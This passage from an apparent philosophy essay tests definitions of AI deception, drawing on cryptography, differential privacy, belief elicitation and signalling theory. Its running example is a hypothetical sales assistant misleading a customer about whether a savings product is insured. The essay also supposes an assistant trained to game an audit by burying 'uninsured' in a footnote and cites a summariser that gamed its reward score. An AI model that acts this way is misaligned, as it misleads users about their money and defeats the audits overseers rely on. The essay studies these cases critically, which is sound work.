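The settling proposal also seems to leave out some cases of misleading people by keeping them in doubt. The player in the shell game points at a shell without settling on an answer, so on this proposal the con man hasn't deceived her about where the penny is. Suppose, too, that a drug company's assistant tells everyone who asks about a dangerous side effect that experts are divided, when they are not. Its users go on wondering for years and keep taking the drug. Sapir and Haas could say that these people settled on a false answer to a different question,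 whether the experts agree. That is plausible for users who accepted the claim about the experts, but it doesn't cover those who were left unsure about that as well. "Inquire further" would also be poor advice for them if inquiring meant asking the same assistant.

### Does it matter that the phrase is vague?

Most useful words are vague, and people can still use them. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care without an exact definition of "reasonable", and there are clear cases of deception even if Ana's case isn't one. A vague definition might even be more accurate than an exact one. If the everyday meaning of "deceive" gives no definite answer in Ana's case, a definition that gave one would depart slightly from that meaning.

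This reply is a good one for anyone who wants to explain the word or regulate the worst conduct. A judge can decide an unclear case by weighing what the law is for, and later judges can follow that decision. Nobody has to suppose that the judge discovered a fact about what the victim believed.

Someone who wants to prove that an assistant doesn't deceive people can't leave such cases to a judge. Some things can be proved despite the vagueness. For example, an assistant that never interacts with anyone has deceived nobody by talking to them, however we make "belief" precise. But a guarantee about a working assistant would probably allow for a small chance of failure, as security proofs do, and to calculate that chance we have to know which outcomes are failures.

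Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, each with a different customer. In 100 of them the customer is clearly deceived, and in another 5,000 the customer ends up like Ana. On the verbal sharpening, the assistant deceived 5,100 people, or 0.51 percent. On the credence and reliance sharpenings, it deceived 100, or 0.01 percent. The claim that it deceives fewer than one customer in a thousand is therefore true on two sharpenings and false on the third. Studying another million conversations wouldn't resolve this, because the sharpenings would still classify customers like Ana differently.

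Cryptographers dealt with a similar problem by replacing the everyday word "secret" with an exact condition. In one standard definition of secure encryption, an attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and wins if she can tell which one it is noticeably more than half the time. This doesn't capture everything people mean by "secret", but it defines winning exactly. Anyone can also see the attacker's guess in the exchange, which isn't true of Ana's belief.

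## Could a definition protect every possible believer?

Cryptographers can prove that an encryption scheme is secure without knowing what an eavesdropper believes. If a definition of deception could work the same way, it wouldn't matter that Ana's beliefs are hard to determine, because an assistant that met the definition would be safe for her whatever she believed.

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) proposed a scheme with a property now called semantic security, which means that an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message can efficiently compute nothing about the original that she couldn't compute without seeing it. Earlier schemes made it hard to recover a whole message but could still leak part of it. Such a leak would ruin a game of poker played over the telephone, where the players have to hide each card's suit and colour as well as the card itself.

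The definition compares guessing games. Suppose a broker's message is "buy" 70 percent of the time and "sell" otherwise. An eavesdropper who sees nothing can be right 70 percent of the time by always guessing "buy". In another game, she sees the encrypted message first and may choose which fact about the message to guess. The scheme is secure if seeing the encrypted message never makes her noticeably more likely to guess correctly. If a tip from the broker's office already lets her guess right 90 percent of the time, seeing the encrypted message mustn't noticeably raise that figure either. *Encryption*, a set of lecture notes by Reyzin, gives a later version that represents whatever she already knows by an arbitrary function of the message.

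Semantic security is equivalent to the definition mentioned earlier, in which an attacker tries to tell two encrypted messages apart. A scheme that meets that definition keeps the message secret whatever the attacker believes, even though the definition doesn't mention her beliefs. However, Goldwasser and Micali consider only eavesdroppers with limited computing power, and they assume that a certain problem in number theory is too hard for such eavesdroppers to solve.

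### What one person's data adds

An attempt to protect privacy in the same way failed. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database shouldn't let anyone learn anything about an individual that couldn't be learned without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that this is impossible in general for a useful database. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, explain why with an example. Suppose Terry Gross's exact height is a secret, and an adversary knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights then lets the adversary work out her height, even if she isn't in it.

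Their proof generalizes this. It starts with any useful answer that people can't guess in advance, such as whether most people in a town smoke, and any secret, such as whether Terry has a certain disease. The adversary is told that Terry has the disease if and only if most people in the town smoke. If she thinks the town is equally likely to go either way, this tells her nothing about Terry's health until the survey comes out, when she learns whether Terry has the disease. Dwork and Naor admit that such an adversary is "arguably contrived", but a guarantee that covers everyone has to cover her too. They conclude that the obstacle is the database's usefulness, since a database that released nothing would be perfectly private.

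Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's goal with a relative one. It limits how much the published results can depend on any one person's data. Let K be a procedure that adds some randomness to its results, and let D₁ and D₂ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. K is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) is in S],

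where ε is a small number chosen in advance. If ε is 0.1, removing someone's record can't make any result more than about 1.105 times as likely, or less likely by more than the same factor.

For example, suppose a survey asks people whether they smoke, and a random device makes each person tell the truth with probability 0.525 and lie with probability 0.475. The ratio of these probabilities is about e^0.1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that Terry smokes would raise it to only 0.525 after seeing Terry answer "yes". Yet a million answers would reveal the share of smokers to within about one percentage point, because most of the random errors cancel out.

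Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, state the guarantee in terms of belief. They imagine an insurance company that learns from a study that smoking causes lung disease, and then raises its premiums for smokers, including Alice. The study has greatly changed the company's beliefs about her, so no useful guarantee could limit how much a study changes the company's beliefs for every possible set of starting beliefs. But the company would have drawn nearly the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study.

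They therefore compare the company's beliefs after a study that used Alice's data with its beliefs after the same study without it. Whatever the company believed at first, the probabilities it gives to any claim in these two cases differ by at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 when ε is 0.1. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies such guarantees to the 2020 US census, also allows the attacker to know everything about the procedure except the random noise, and to start with almost any beliefs that don't depend on that noise.

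### Never lowering confidence in the truth

A rule against deception modeled on semantic security would forbid messages that lower any receiver's confidence in the truth, whatever she believed beforehand. Fagin and colleagues define privacy by the reverse rule. A fact stays private if nothing the database discloses can make any user more confident of it, even if users become less confident. However, they require this only "subject to prior knowledge constraints", meaning for users whose earlier knowledge fits certain assumptions.

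The rule for deception fails without such assumptions. Let t be the probability that the assistant would send a message if the truth is as it is, and f the probability that it would send the same message if some false possibility were true instead. Consider a receiver who gives a credence of 0.5 to each. By Bayes' rule, her credence in the truth after the message is

t / (t + f),

which is below 0.5 whenever f is greater than t. So if a message is likelier under some false possibility than under the truth, it misleads this receiver.

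Suppose the savings product is uninsured, and the assistant truthfully tells Ana that the provider is a licensed bank. It says this whenever the provider is licensed, which is true for 90 percent of insured products and 30 percent of uninsured ones. If Ana knows these figures and starts with a credence of 0.5 that the product is uninsured, she correctly lowers it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25, and so moves away from the truth. An assistant that mentioned the licence without saying that the product was uninsured would deserve some suspicion, but the rule would also forbid a public register from listing the bank as licensed.

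Suppose the product is either insured or uninsured, and the assistant might send a certain message in either case. The rule forbids sending a message that is more likely in the false case than in the true one. For the assistant to follow the rule in both cases, the message must be equally likely in each, so Ana learns nothing from it. The only informative messages left are ones that the assistant would send in one case and never in the other. Even an honest assistant that gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred would break the rule whenever it made a mistake.

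With more than two possibilities, even perfectly reliable statements can break the rule. When the assistant truthfully told Ana that the product was still on sale, her credence in the correct belief that the bank wasn't selling an insured product fell from 2/3 to 1/2.

It might be enough for messages to raise people's confidence in the truth on average. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove that they do if receivers follow Bayes' rule and know how likely each message is in each case. If the product is uninsured, Ana has a 30 percent chance of hearing about the licence, which lowers her credence in the truth to 0.25. She has a 70 percent chance of hearing nothing about a licence, which would happen with only 10 percent of insured products, so her credence in the truth then rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875. On average, her credence in the truth is about 0.69, up from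 0.5.

This holds whatever Ana believed at first, but it can fail if she is wrong about how the assistant behaves. Suppose the assistant has learned to describe the provider of every uninsured product as a licensed bank, whether or not it is one. Ana still thinks it says this about only 30 percent of uninsured products, so she ends up with a credence of 0.25 that each one is uninsured. If she knew about the assistant's habit, her credence would be about 0.53. The theorem therefore protects people who know how the assistant decides what to say, who are the hardest to deceive.

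Hart and Rinott also warn that the result can fail for a true claim that covers several possibilities. In their example, the claim is true in two of three equally likely possibilities. If a particular one of those two is the actual one, the receiver's average credence in the claim falls slightly, from 0.667 to 0.657.

### Every way of reading a message

If we try to protect people who may read messages in any way at all, every message, including silence, misleads some possible receiver. For any given message, someone could have a credence of 0.5 in a true claim and think the assistant is twice as likely to send that message if the claim is false as if it is true. After receiving it, her credence falls to 1/3. This assumes the assistant could have sent something else, because a message it was certain to send would give her no information.

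This is generally true of communication when the messages themselves don't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) shows that swapping the messages in any stable pattern of such communication produces another stable pattern, provided the audience swaps its interpretations too. The speaker's and the audience's interests therefore don't determine what a message means.

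One customer, Ana, might take the assistant at its word, while another, Viktor, is convinced that sales assistants say the opposite of the truth. The product is uninsured. Each customer starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is, and thinks their own reading of the assistant is right 95 percent of the time. If the assistant says that the product is uninsured, Ana's credence in the truth rises to 0.95 and Viktor's falls to 0.05. If it says that the product is insured, the results are reversed. It could help both by telling each of them something different in private, but it would have to know how each of them reads it, and it would have to lie to Viktor.

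On Sobel's definition, a message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another one that would have left the receiver closer to the truth, in a sense he makes exact. One of his reasons for not using the receiver's earlier beliefs as the comparison is that a speaker may then have no way to avoid deceiving her. Under his definition, a speaker with a finite number of possible messages always has one that doesn't deceive a given receiver. But this result is for a single receiver who reads each message in a fixed way. It doesn't give the assistant an announcement that deceives neither Ana nor Viktor, because each of the two statements about insurance leaves one of them further from the truth than the other statement would have.

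Cryptographers don't face this problem because an eavesdropper can't learn the secret by misreading an encrypted message. If a scheme is safe from the best-informed eavesdropper, it is safe from the others too. The census analysis can likewise assume that the attacker knows exactly how the procedure works, since a less informed attacker would be no harder to protect against. But the victims of deception are often people who misread the message, so a definition that assumes everyone reads it correctly leaves them out.

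### Limiting influence

Differential privacy suggests another rule, limiting how much a message can change anyone's mind. We could require that, for any two possibilities, a message be at most e^0.1 times as likely under one as under the other. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by the ratio of these likelihoods, so no message could change anyone's odds by more than a factor of about 1.105, whatever their starting odds. This assumes that people know how likely each message is under each possibility, so Viktor could still draw the wrong conclusion if he doesn't.

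The limit works for people who do know. If the product is uninsured and Ana starts with a credence of 0.5, her credence that it is insured can rise only to 0.525. But the rule also forbids teaching her the truth. If she asks whether the product is insured and the assistant truthfully says no, her credence that it is uninsured can rise only to 0.525. Abdulhai and colleagues make the same objection to measuring deception by how far a listener's beliefs move, since such a measure can't distinguish updates toward the truth from misleading ones.

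Applying the limit to each message instead of the whole conversation doesn't solve this. Thirty messages could multiply her odds by e^3, or about 20, which is enough to raise her credence in a claim from 0.5 to 0.95, whether the claim is true or false.

A rule that limited only movement away from the truth would still limit movement in both directions for any message the assistant might send whether or not the product is insured. The message couldn't favour "insured" by more than a factor of 1.105 when the product is uninsured, and it couldn't favour "uninsured" by more than that when the product is insured. The only exceptions are messages that the assistant would never send in one of the two cases. The statement about the licence is three times as likely if the product is insured, so the rule would forbid it, along with most ordinary evidence.

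Differential privacy avoids this trouble because it protects one fact and lets people learn a different one. The survey can hide whether Terry smokes and still reveal how many people do, because a million small influences add up. Ana wants to know about one product, and the limit would restrict the answer she gets about it. Dwork and Naor make a related point about encryption. Encryption can keep a secret and still be useful because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, whereas a database has no key to separate its users from its adversaries. Ana is likewise both the person the assistant should inform and the person it might mislead.

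Leaving out the assistant's sales commission would be a closer parallel to leaving out one person's data. We could require that the assistant's messages be almost equally likely whether or not its maker earns anything from the sale. Ana would then draw nearly the same conclusions in both cases, whatever she believed at first, as long as she read the messages in the same way. This is a sensible requirement, and it would not restrict honest teaching. But an assistant that called every product insured, with or without a commission, would also comply, because the rule limits how much the commission affects Ana's beliefs without requiring those beliefs to be true.

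### Choosing which believers to protect

A rule that forbids misleading people without forbidding ordinary honest conversation therefore can't cover every possible receiver, only a narrower class. Abdulhai and colleagues in effect choose a class with one member, the trusting listener of their formal model, which excludes anyone who discounts sales talk.

Sobel observes that what counts as deception will generally depend on which behaviour we regard as reasonable in a receiver. Consumer regulators also use a standard of reasonableness. Sobel calls a receiver credulous if she takes every statement literally, and rational if she allows correctly for the speaker's strategy. Suppose an assistant calls every product "very safe", and half of them are. A rational customer ignores the phrase and keeps her credence of 0.5 that a product is safe, while a credulous customer becomes certain that it is.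 If the product is unsafe, the assistant has misled only the credulous customer, though it said the same thing to both.

When cryptographers are unsure how powerful an attacker might be, they can assume she is more powerful than she probably is. This may make the scheme slower or more expensive, but it errs on the side of security. We have no safe side to err on when we choose which believers a definition of deception should protect. If we include people who take every mention of a licence as a sign of insurance, an assistant can't tell anyone that a bank is licensed without breaking the rule. If we leave them out, it can use true statements about licences to sell them uninsured products.

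We can't work out mathematically whether many savers draw that inference. We would have to ask them or watch what they do. Choosing the class therefore means making a substantive assumption about people, and Ana can rely on a proof that an assistant misleads nobody in the class only as much as she can rely on the assumption that she belongs to it.

The definition in the survey *AI Deception* depends on the receiver's actual beliefs, so it doesn't need to cover a class of possible receivers, but it requires that there be a fact about what those beliefs are. Covering such a class was meant to avoid that requirement. But the calculations gave every receiver an exact credence and exact views about how likely each message was, so they left out anyone with an imprecise credence.

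## Can a test or a person's conduct stand in for her belief?

Doctors often define obesity as a body-mass index of at least 30. The cut-off misclassifies some muscular people, but any two doctors who measure a patient properly will agree on the diagnosis. We could treat belief the same way. An auditor would ask Ana a standard question under standard conditions, and "Ana believes the product is insured" would mean that she answers "yes". Or the auditor could ignore what Ana says and judge her belief by what she does with her money.

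### What a test has to fix

An elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for getting people to report what they believe. To write one, the auditor has to choose the wording of the question, the answer scale, the incentive, the delay after the conversation, and the comparison group.

Even carefully worded questions can produce answers that don't fit together. The economist Paul Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, compares asking what percentage of players cooperated in a game with asking how likely it is that a randomly chosen player did. He expects the binomial distribution to link the two answers, as it would if each player's choice were a separate toss of the same coin. But he reports that Leo and Stelnicki found people's beliefs don't follow it. These people needn't be confused. Suppose a customer thinks that either all ten of a bank's products are insured or none is, and gives each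 possibility a 50 percent chance. She thinks a randomly chosen product has a 50 percent chance of being insured, yet she is certain that the number insured isn't five.

The scale matters because the uncertain Ana, whose credence is 0.7, will probably say "yes" if her only options are "yes" and "no". If she can answer with a percentage, she will say 70, and the auditor will need a cut-off. The delay matters because the effects of talking to a persuasive AI can fade by more than half within a month. The comparison group also matters. Suppose 31 percent of customers who use the assistant wrongly think the product is insured, compared with 22 percent of people who read nothing and 5 percent of people who read the bank's official leaflet. The assistant's effect is then 9 points if it replaces nothing and 26 points if it replaces the leaflet.

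Most customers would never take the test, so for them the definition has to rely on the answer they *would* have given. If Ana's answer would vary from one occasion to the next, there may be no fact about which answer she would have given either.

### Paying people to be honest

Economists often pay people for accurate reports, so that careless or insincere answers cost them money on average. A popular method, the binarized scoring rule, gives people a higher chance of winning a prize the more accurate their reports are. Suppose the prize is $8 and Ana reports a probability q that the product is insured. Her chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error of her report, so it is 1 − (1 − q)² if the product is insured and 1 − q² if it isn't.

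If she honestly reports 0.7, she has a 91 percent chance of winning if the product is insured and a 51 percent chance if it isn't. Given her credence, her overall chance is 0.7 × 91 + 0.3 × 51, or 79 percent. If she reports 0.5, her chance is 75 percent either way. Squared error is strictly proper, so if she wants the best chance of winning, honesty is always best, whatever her attitude to risk. But misreporting a credence c as q lowers her overall chance by only (q − c)², which is tiny when the misreport is small. Reporting 0.6 would lower it by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents.

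To find out whether people respond to the rule as intended, a researcher has to know what they believe. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, did this by telling students the answer. For example, they told students that a randomly selected urn had a 3 in 10 chance of being red, then asked how likely it was to be red. When students could see how each report would affect their chances of winning, 41.5 percent of their reports were wrong. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced this to 32.5 percent, though the reduction could have been due to luck. When students were told only that honesty would give them the best chance of winning, 21.7 percent of reports were wrong.

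When the payments were displayed, the wrong reports tended towards 50 percent. One student explained that sticking to 50–50 gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn it was. This student seems to have understood the question and the payments, and to have preferred a guaranteed 75 percent chance to one that depended on the urn but was slightly higher on average.

The choice of protocol can also change what a study finds. Danz and colleagues ran two versions of a well-known experiment on gender and competition. When participants didn't see the details of the payments, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why men chose to compete more often. The gender gap in confidence disappeared in the version that showed participants those details.

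Later studies differ on how general the problem is. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a 2024 review by the same authors (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule led to larger errors than asking people without paying them for accuracy.

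However, Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, saw few errors on easy questions. When they asked people for the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red, 96.6 percent of those paid by the binarized rule correctly said 60 percent, as did 92.1 percent of those who saw no details of the payments. Healy and Kagel suspect that the response format explains much of the difference from the Pittsburgh study, because the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider and their own participants typed a number. If so, defining belief by a protocol is a problem, because the definition would depend on details such as whether people use a slider.

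They also tried a rule that rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks the chance of an event is 60 percent has a 52 percent chance of winning if she reports 60 and a 60 percent chance if she reports 100. Even so, 89.8 percent of people working alone gave the honest answer. Perhaps most people answer such questions honestly out of habit and pay little attention to the incentive.

In part of the study, pairs of people had to agree on a number by typing messages to each other. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, reproduce one pair's discussion of a question about the capital of Australia. Working alone, one had answered 90 percent and the other 48, and neither sounded sure. They settled on 90 after noticing that a higher number would raise one of the displayed chances of winning. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Queensland, Healy reports little sign of deliberate misreporting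 but says that people "often don't formulate a precise belief".

A payment rule can make it worthwhile for someone with a credence of 0.7 to report 0.7, but someone with no exact credence has no exact number to report honestly. This is a deeper difficulty than the pull towards 50 percent. The protocol still records a number, and if belief is defined as the recorded answer, that number is her belief. The definition is exact only because it ignores whether she already held that belief or just produced a number when asked.

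Payment can also distort a choice that the researcher wants to study. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes someone who answers a test question and then earns money for judging how likely her answer is to be right. Suppose she is sure that D, one of four options, is wrong but has no idea which of the others is right. A right answer pays $1, and the binarized rule then gives her a chance of winning $8, which reaches certainty if her judgment is perfectly accurate. She can expect about $6.56 in total if she picks A, but she gets $8 if she picks D and reports that it is certainly wrong. A yes-or-no question about insurance avoids this problem, because her expected payment under the rule is the same whether her answer has a 70 percent or a 30 percent chance of being right.

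### One message, two wordings

Suppose a protocol fixes everything except the wording of the question. An auditor randomly assigns 1,000 people to read an AI's message about an uninsured savings product and another 1,000 to read nothing, then asks them all whether the product is insured. A second auditor repeats the trial with 2,000 new people but words the question slightly differently. The table shows how many people in each group wrongly said the product was insured.

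| Question | Read the message | Read nothing | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this product insured?" | 31% | 22% | 9 points | about 5 to 13 |
| "Is this product insured or uninsured?" | 27% | 24% | 3 points | about −1 to 7 |

If a message counts as misleading when the whole interval lies above zero, the AI's message is misleading when we use the short question but not when we use the longer one. Both results follow exactly from their protocols, and both questions are about the same proposition, so we can't explain the conflict by saying they measure beliefs about different things.

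Some of the conflict could be due to chance. The gap is 6 points bigger with the short question, but the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 11 points. Larger trials would reduce this uncertainty. If the true gaps are 9 and 3 points and each group has 10,000 people, the intervals shrink to roughly 8 to 10 and 2 to 4, and both auditors would find that the message misleads people. But if the law tolerated effects of up to 5 points, they would still reach opposite verdicts, even with more participants.

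A regulator could pick one wording of the question as the test of belief, as doctors picked a body-mass index of 30 as the threshold for obesity. She might sensibly choose the wording whose answers best predict what people do with their savings. But then conduct would be the real standard, and the question only a convenient substitute for it.

Developers could also train assistants to satisfy an official protocol. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that learned to write summaries by maximising a score meant to predict human ratings. Eventually its summaries scored highly while people rated them poorly. Similarly, an assistant trained to get users to answer the longer question correctly might learn to put the word "uninsured" in a footnote, because people who had half noticed the word would recognise it in the question. They would pass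 the test, but many might still deposit their money as if the product were insured.

### The people behind the average

Neither trial requires anyone to have a belief, because there is a plain fact about which answer each person gave. Let Y₁ be 1 if a person would wrongly say "insured" after reading the message and 0 if she wouldn't, and let Y₀ be defined the same way for when she reads nothing. The average effect of the message is the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀. Because the auditor assigned people at random, each group's answers give a fair estimate of one of these averages. If a person's answer is partly a matter of chance, Y₁ and Y₀ can be her probabilities of giving the wrong answer. The average effect is still well defined then, and it would be even if every participant were in between believing and not believing.

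But very different effects on individuals could have produced the same trial result. With the short question, the message might have changed the answers of 9 percent of people from right to wrong and affected nobody else. Or it might have misled 31 percent while making another 22 percent suspicious enough to answer correctly. Or it might have raised everyone's chance of giving the wrong answer from 0.22 to 0.31, in which case no particular people switched.

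If each person's answers are fixed, and ignoring sampling error, between 90 and 310 of the 310 readers who answered wrongly would have answered correctly without the message. So the chance that the message caused a particular reader's mistake is between 29 and 100 percent. A court could not determine from the trial data alone whether the message probably misled a particular saver.

### Readiness to act

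People don't always act on the beliefs they state. Healy's slides list experiments that asked people what they expected another player to do in a game and then checked whether they chose the best reply. In most of these experiments, people usually did. In one, with three options for each player, 69.4 percent of choices were best replies to the stated beliefs, about twice what random choice would produce. But Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker studied 14 such games and found that people's choices didn't match their stated beliefs. Asking people what they expect may also change what they do. One study found that people contributed less to a common fund after reporting their expectations, another found that they contributed more, and several studies of other games found no effect.

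Frank Ramsey thought conduct was the better guide. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", he proposed that the strength of a belief is the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Healy and Kagel list him among the theorists who rejected relying on unpaid reports.

Ramsey's example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the way but isn't certain. He sets off, and sees a man some distance away across the fields. Should he go over and ask? Let p be his confidence that he is on the right road, D the cost of taking the wrong one, and f the cost of going to ask. If the man is sure to know the way, asking is worthwhile when

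(1 − p) × D > f.

Suppose the wrong road would delay him by an hour, and he would go at most 15 minutes out of his way to ask for directions. Then 1 − p, the probability he gives to being on the wrong road, is 15/60, so his confidence that he is on the right one is 0.75. We can infer this from the detour he would accept, without him having to state a number.

When Ana tells her brother to check the insurance, she is doing much the same thing. But if a mistake would be as bad for her as losing $1,000, and sending the message is about as bad as losing $2, asking is worthwhile if she thinks the chance she is wrong is above 0.2 percent. Her message therefore shows only that her credence is below 0.998. Her half deposit shows more, but how much more depends on what she wants as well as what she believes.

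### Acting as if it were true

Ramsey used conduct to measure belief. Biologists who study deception in animals can go further and leave belief out, because they needn't decide whether a firefly believes anything. Kenton and colleagues borrow a definition from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's 2005 book on animal communication. A signal Y is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The receiver registers Y.
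- The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaler and that is appropriate if Y means X.
- X is not true.

Kenton and colleagues chose this definition mainly to avoid attributing intentions to an AI, but it doesn't mention the receiver's beliefs either. It clearly counts as deception a bluff by Pluribus that makes a poker player fold. Folding would be appropriate if the program had the better hand, but it doesn't, and it gains when the player folds. We needn't ask whether the player believed that the program had the better hand or merely thought it slightly more likely than not.

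They count a response as benefiting the AI if it leads to a higher reward under the system's training objective. This separates deception from error, since a false statement that doesn't increase the reward is only a mistake. The receiver needn't lose anything, so white lies count as deception. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) quotes Brian Skyrms, who instead requires that the sender gain at the receiver's expense.

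Kenton and colleagues add that withholding a signal can be deceptive. Searcy and Nowicki left this out because biologists mostly don't expect the animals they study to cooperate, whereas people do expect an AI assistant to cooperate. The addition makes it harder to say what X is. If the assistant usually warns customers about uninsured products, its silence plausibly means a product is insured, but if it has never mentioned insurance to anyone, its silence may not mean anything.

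### What would be appropriate?

Ana's case clearly meets the other conditions, so the verdict depends on whether half a deposit is appropriate if the statement means that the product is insured.

Perhaps an appropriate response is the best one available if X is true. Someone certain of the insurance would invest all her money whatever she stood to gain or lose, because a credence of 1 is above every possible threshold for investing. Ana held back half because she had doubts, so on this reading the assistant didn't deceive her. It also wouldn't deceive any other customer who hedged, however much money it collected from them.

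This reading also makes the verdict depend on Ana's reasons. If she had kept half her money for the roof, depositing the rest would have been the best thing to do if the product was insured, and the assistant would have deceived her. The transcript and the bank statement could be identical whether she held the money back for the roof or because of her doubts, so an auditor would have to find out her reason. But her doubts are part of what the definition was supposed to leave out.

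We could instead call a response appropriate if it is sensible for someone who has heard the statement and can't be sure it is true. Half a deposit then looks very reasonable. But the sensible amount to deposit depends on how much she trusts the assistant, which is another fact about what she believes.

A looser standard would remove the need to ask about Ana's doubts. It would count a response as appropriate if it is closer to what would be best if X were true than what she would have done without the signal. Ana would otherwise have deposited nothing, and if the product were insured, depositing half would have been better than that, so by this standard the assistant deceived her. The standard depends on what she would have done without the signal, and it counts an assistant as deceptive even if it gets only one extra dollar out of a customer, but it handles Ana's case well.

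Biologists have an independent way to judge whether a response is appropriate. When a male firefly flies towards a copied mating signal, he does what would help him reproduce if a mate had sent it, and natural selection explains why males respond that way. There is no comparable standard for the right response to a savings product. Kenton and colleagues point out that benefits to the signaler are easier to measure in an AI than in an animal, because designers choose the AI's objective. Benefits to the receiver are harder to measure, because people want many different things from their savings.

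A person's conduct can also match a false claim that she doesn't believe. Suppose a lawyer knows that the product is uninsured. She deposits all her savings because the assistant says it is insured, expecting to win a large settlement if the bank fails. Her deposit is what would be best if the statement were true, and the assistant earns its reward. Under the signalling definition, the assistant deceived her, although she knew the truth throughout. Tarsney, who defines manipulation by its effects on people's choices, wouldn't even have to call this manipulation, because she would presumably endorse her choice after being told everything relevant.

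The survey *AI Deception* answers the lawyer's case by requiring the receiver's action to be a rational response to a belief, and the belief behind the lawyer's deposit is true. But this requirement makes the definition depend on the receiver's belief again, so we still have to ask what Ana believes.

### False beliefs that change nothing

Otto, a pensioner with no savings, asks the assistant about the product out of curiosity. The assistant tells him that the product is insured. He is completely convinced, but he never acts on the belief. The assistant may well have deceived him on the traditional definition, but it didn't on the signalling definition, because he did nothing in response that benefited the assistant.

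For someone who mainly wants to prevent financial harm, this is a reasonable result. The signalling definition also covers more false beliefs than one might expect, because rating an answer can count as the relevant conduct. Suppose Otto gives the assistant's answer a high rating, and the assistant's developer uses such ratings as a reward. The high rating is appropriate if the answer is true, and it benefits the assistant. So if a chatbot tells a student the wrong date for a battle and the student rates the answer highly, the definition covers the case even if the student never uses the date. It would not cover a student who believed the date just as firmly but closed the window without rating the answer.

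If only actual responses count, the timing of the verdict is also odd. Suppose Otto inherits some money two years later, remembers what he heard, and deposits it all. The assistant's statement wasn't deceptive until the day he made the deposit, so an auditor who reviewed the conversation a week earlier would have had to clear the statement.

*AI Deception* avoids this by counting potential benefits as well as actual ones. Ramsey made a similar allowance for belief: a belief need never lead to action, as long as it would in suitable circumstances, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it. If readiness to act is enough, the assistant deceived Otto on the day he asked, because he would have deposited his money if he had had any.

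Arsenic would poison almost anyone who swallowed enough of it, but people's readiness to act often varies more with the circumstances. The divided Ana would deposit everything if she got the form while reading the assistant's page, and nothing if it arrived with the evening paper. To say whether she is ready to act as if the product were insured, we would have to decide which of these circumstances is suitable.

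## Can a definition leave out what the person actually believes?

Ana's answers depend on how an auditor words the question, and her readiness to act depends on what she is reading at the time. Some definitions of deception are therefore meant to avoid deciding whether she believes the product is insured. They rely instead on how her present view compares with the one she would reach after looking into the matter, on how a reasonable customer would have understood the assistant's statement, or on the statement alone.

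### What she would endorse on reflection

Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal if she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. Information is "available" if people in general can get it, as with records on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that she learns every relevant fact, reasons well, or draws the right conclusion from the information she sees.

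Tarsney deliberately keeps the conditions modest. Researchers could put people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude, but nobody can find out what a perfectly rational Ana would think. He also wants to stop AI systems from misleading people for their own good. If deceiving people meant leading them away from what the evidence supports, a system could hide a vaccine's side effects to preserve people's justified confidence that vaccines are generally safe, and this would not count as deception. Under his definition, the system deceives them about the side effects, because they would endorse a different view of the side effects if they had seen all the information.

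In his simplest example, someone has a credence of p in a proposition and would have a higher credence, q, under semi-ideal conditions. A statement misleads her if it tends to lower her credence, or to raise it so far past q that it ends up further from q than p is. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, a statement that leaves her below 0.5 or above 0.7 misleads her.

Suppose that if Ana spent an afternoon studying the public register of insured products, she would have a credence of 0.02 that her product is insured. The assistant raised her credence from 0.5 to 0.7, further from 0.02, so it deceived her whether or not a credence of 0.7 counts as a belief.

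For the general case, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between two sets of credences, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the credence a person would have in an answer on reflection and r is their current credence in it, the divergence is the sum of q times the natural logarithm of q/r over all possible answers. When Ana's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, her divergence from her reflective view rises from 0.60 to 1.09.

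The divergence changes if we swap q and r, and Tarsney doesn't choose between the two versions. Suppose Ana is 75 percent confident that her bank will still be in business in ten years. The assistant raises her confidence to 99 percent, but on reflection it would be 90 percent.

| Distance from her reflective view | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Divergence as defined above | 0.072 | 0.144 |
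| Divergence with q and r swapped | 0.092 | 0.071 |

The assistant deceived Ana according to the second row but not according to the other two, even though there is only one yes-or-no question. The rows can conflict because Ana's credence can overshoot 0.9. Scoring rules can't conflict in this way, because they compare her credence with the truth, which is either 0 or 1, and she can't overshoot that.

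### Before, after and on reflection

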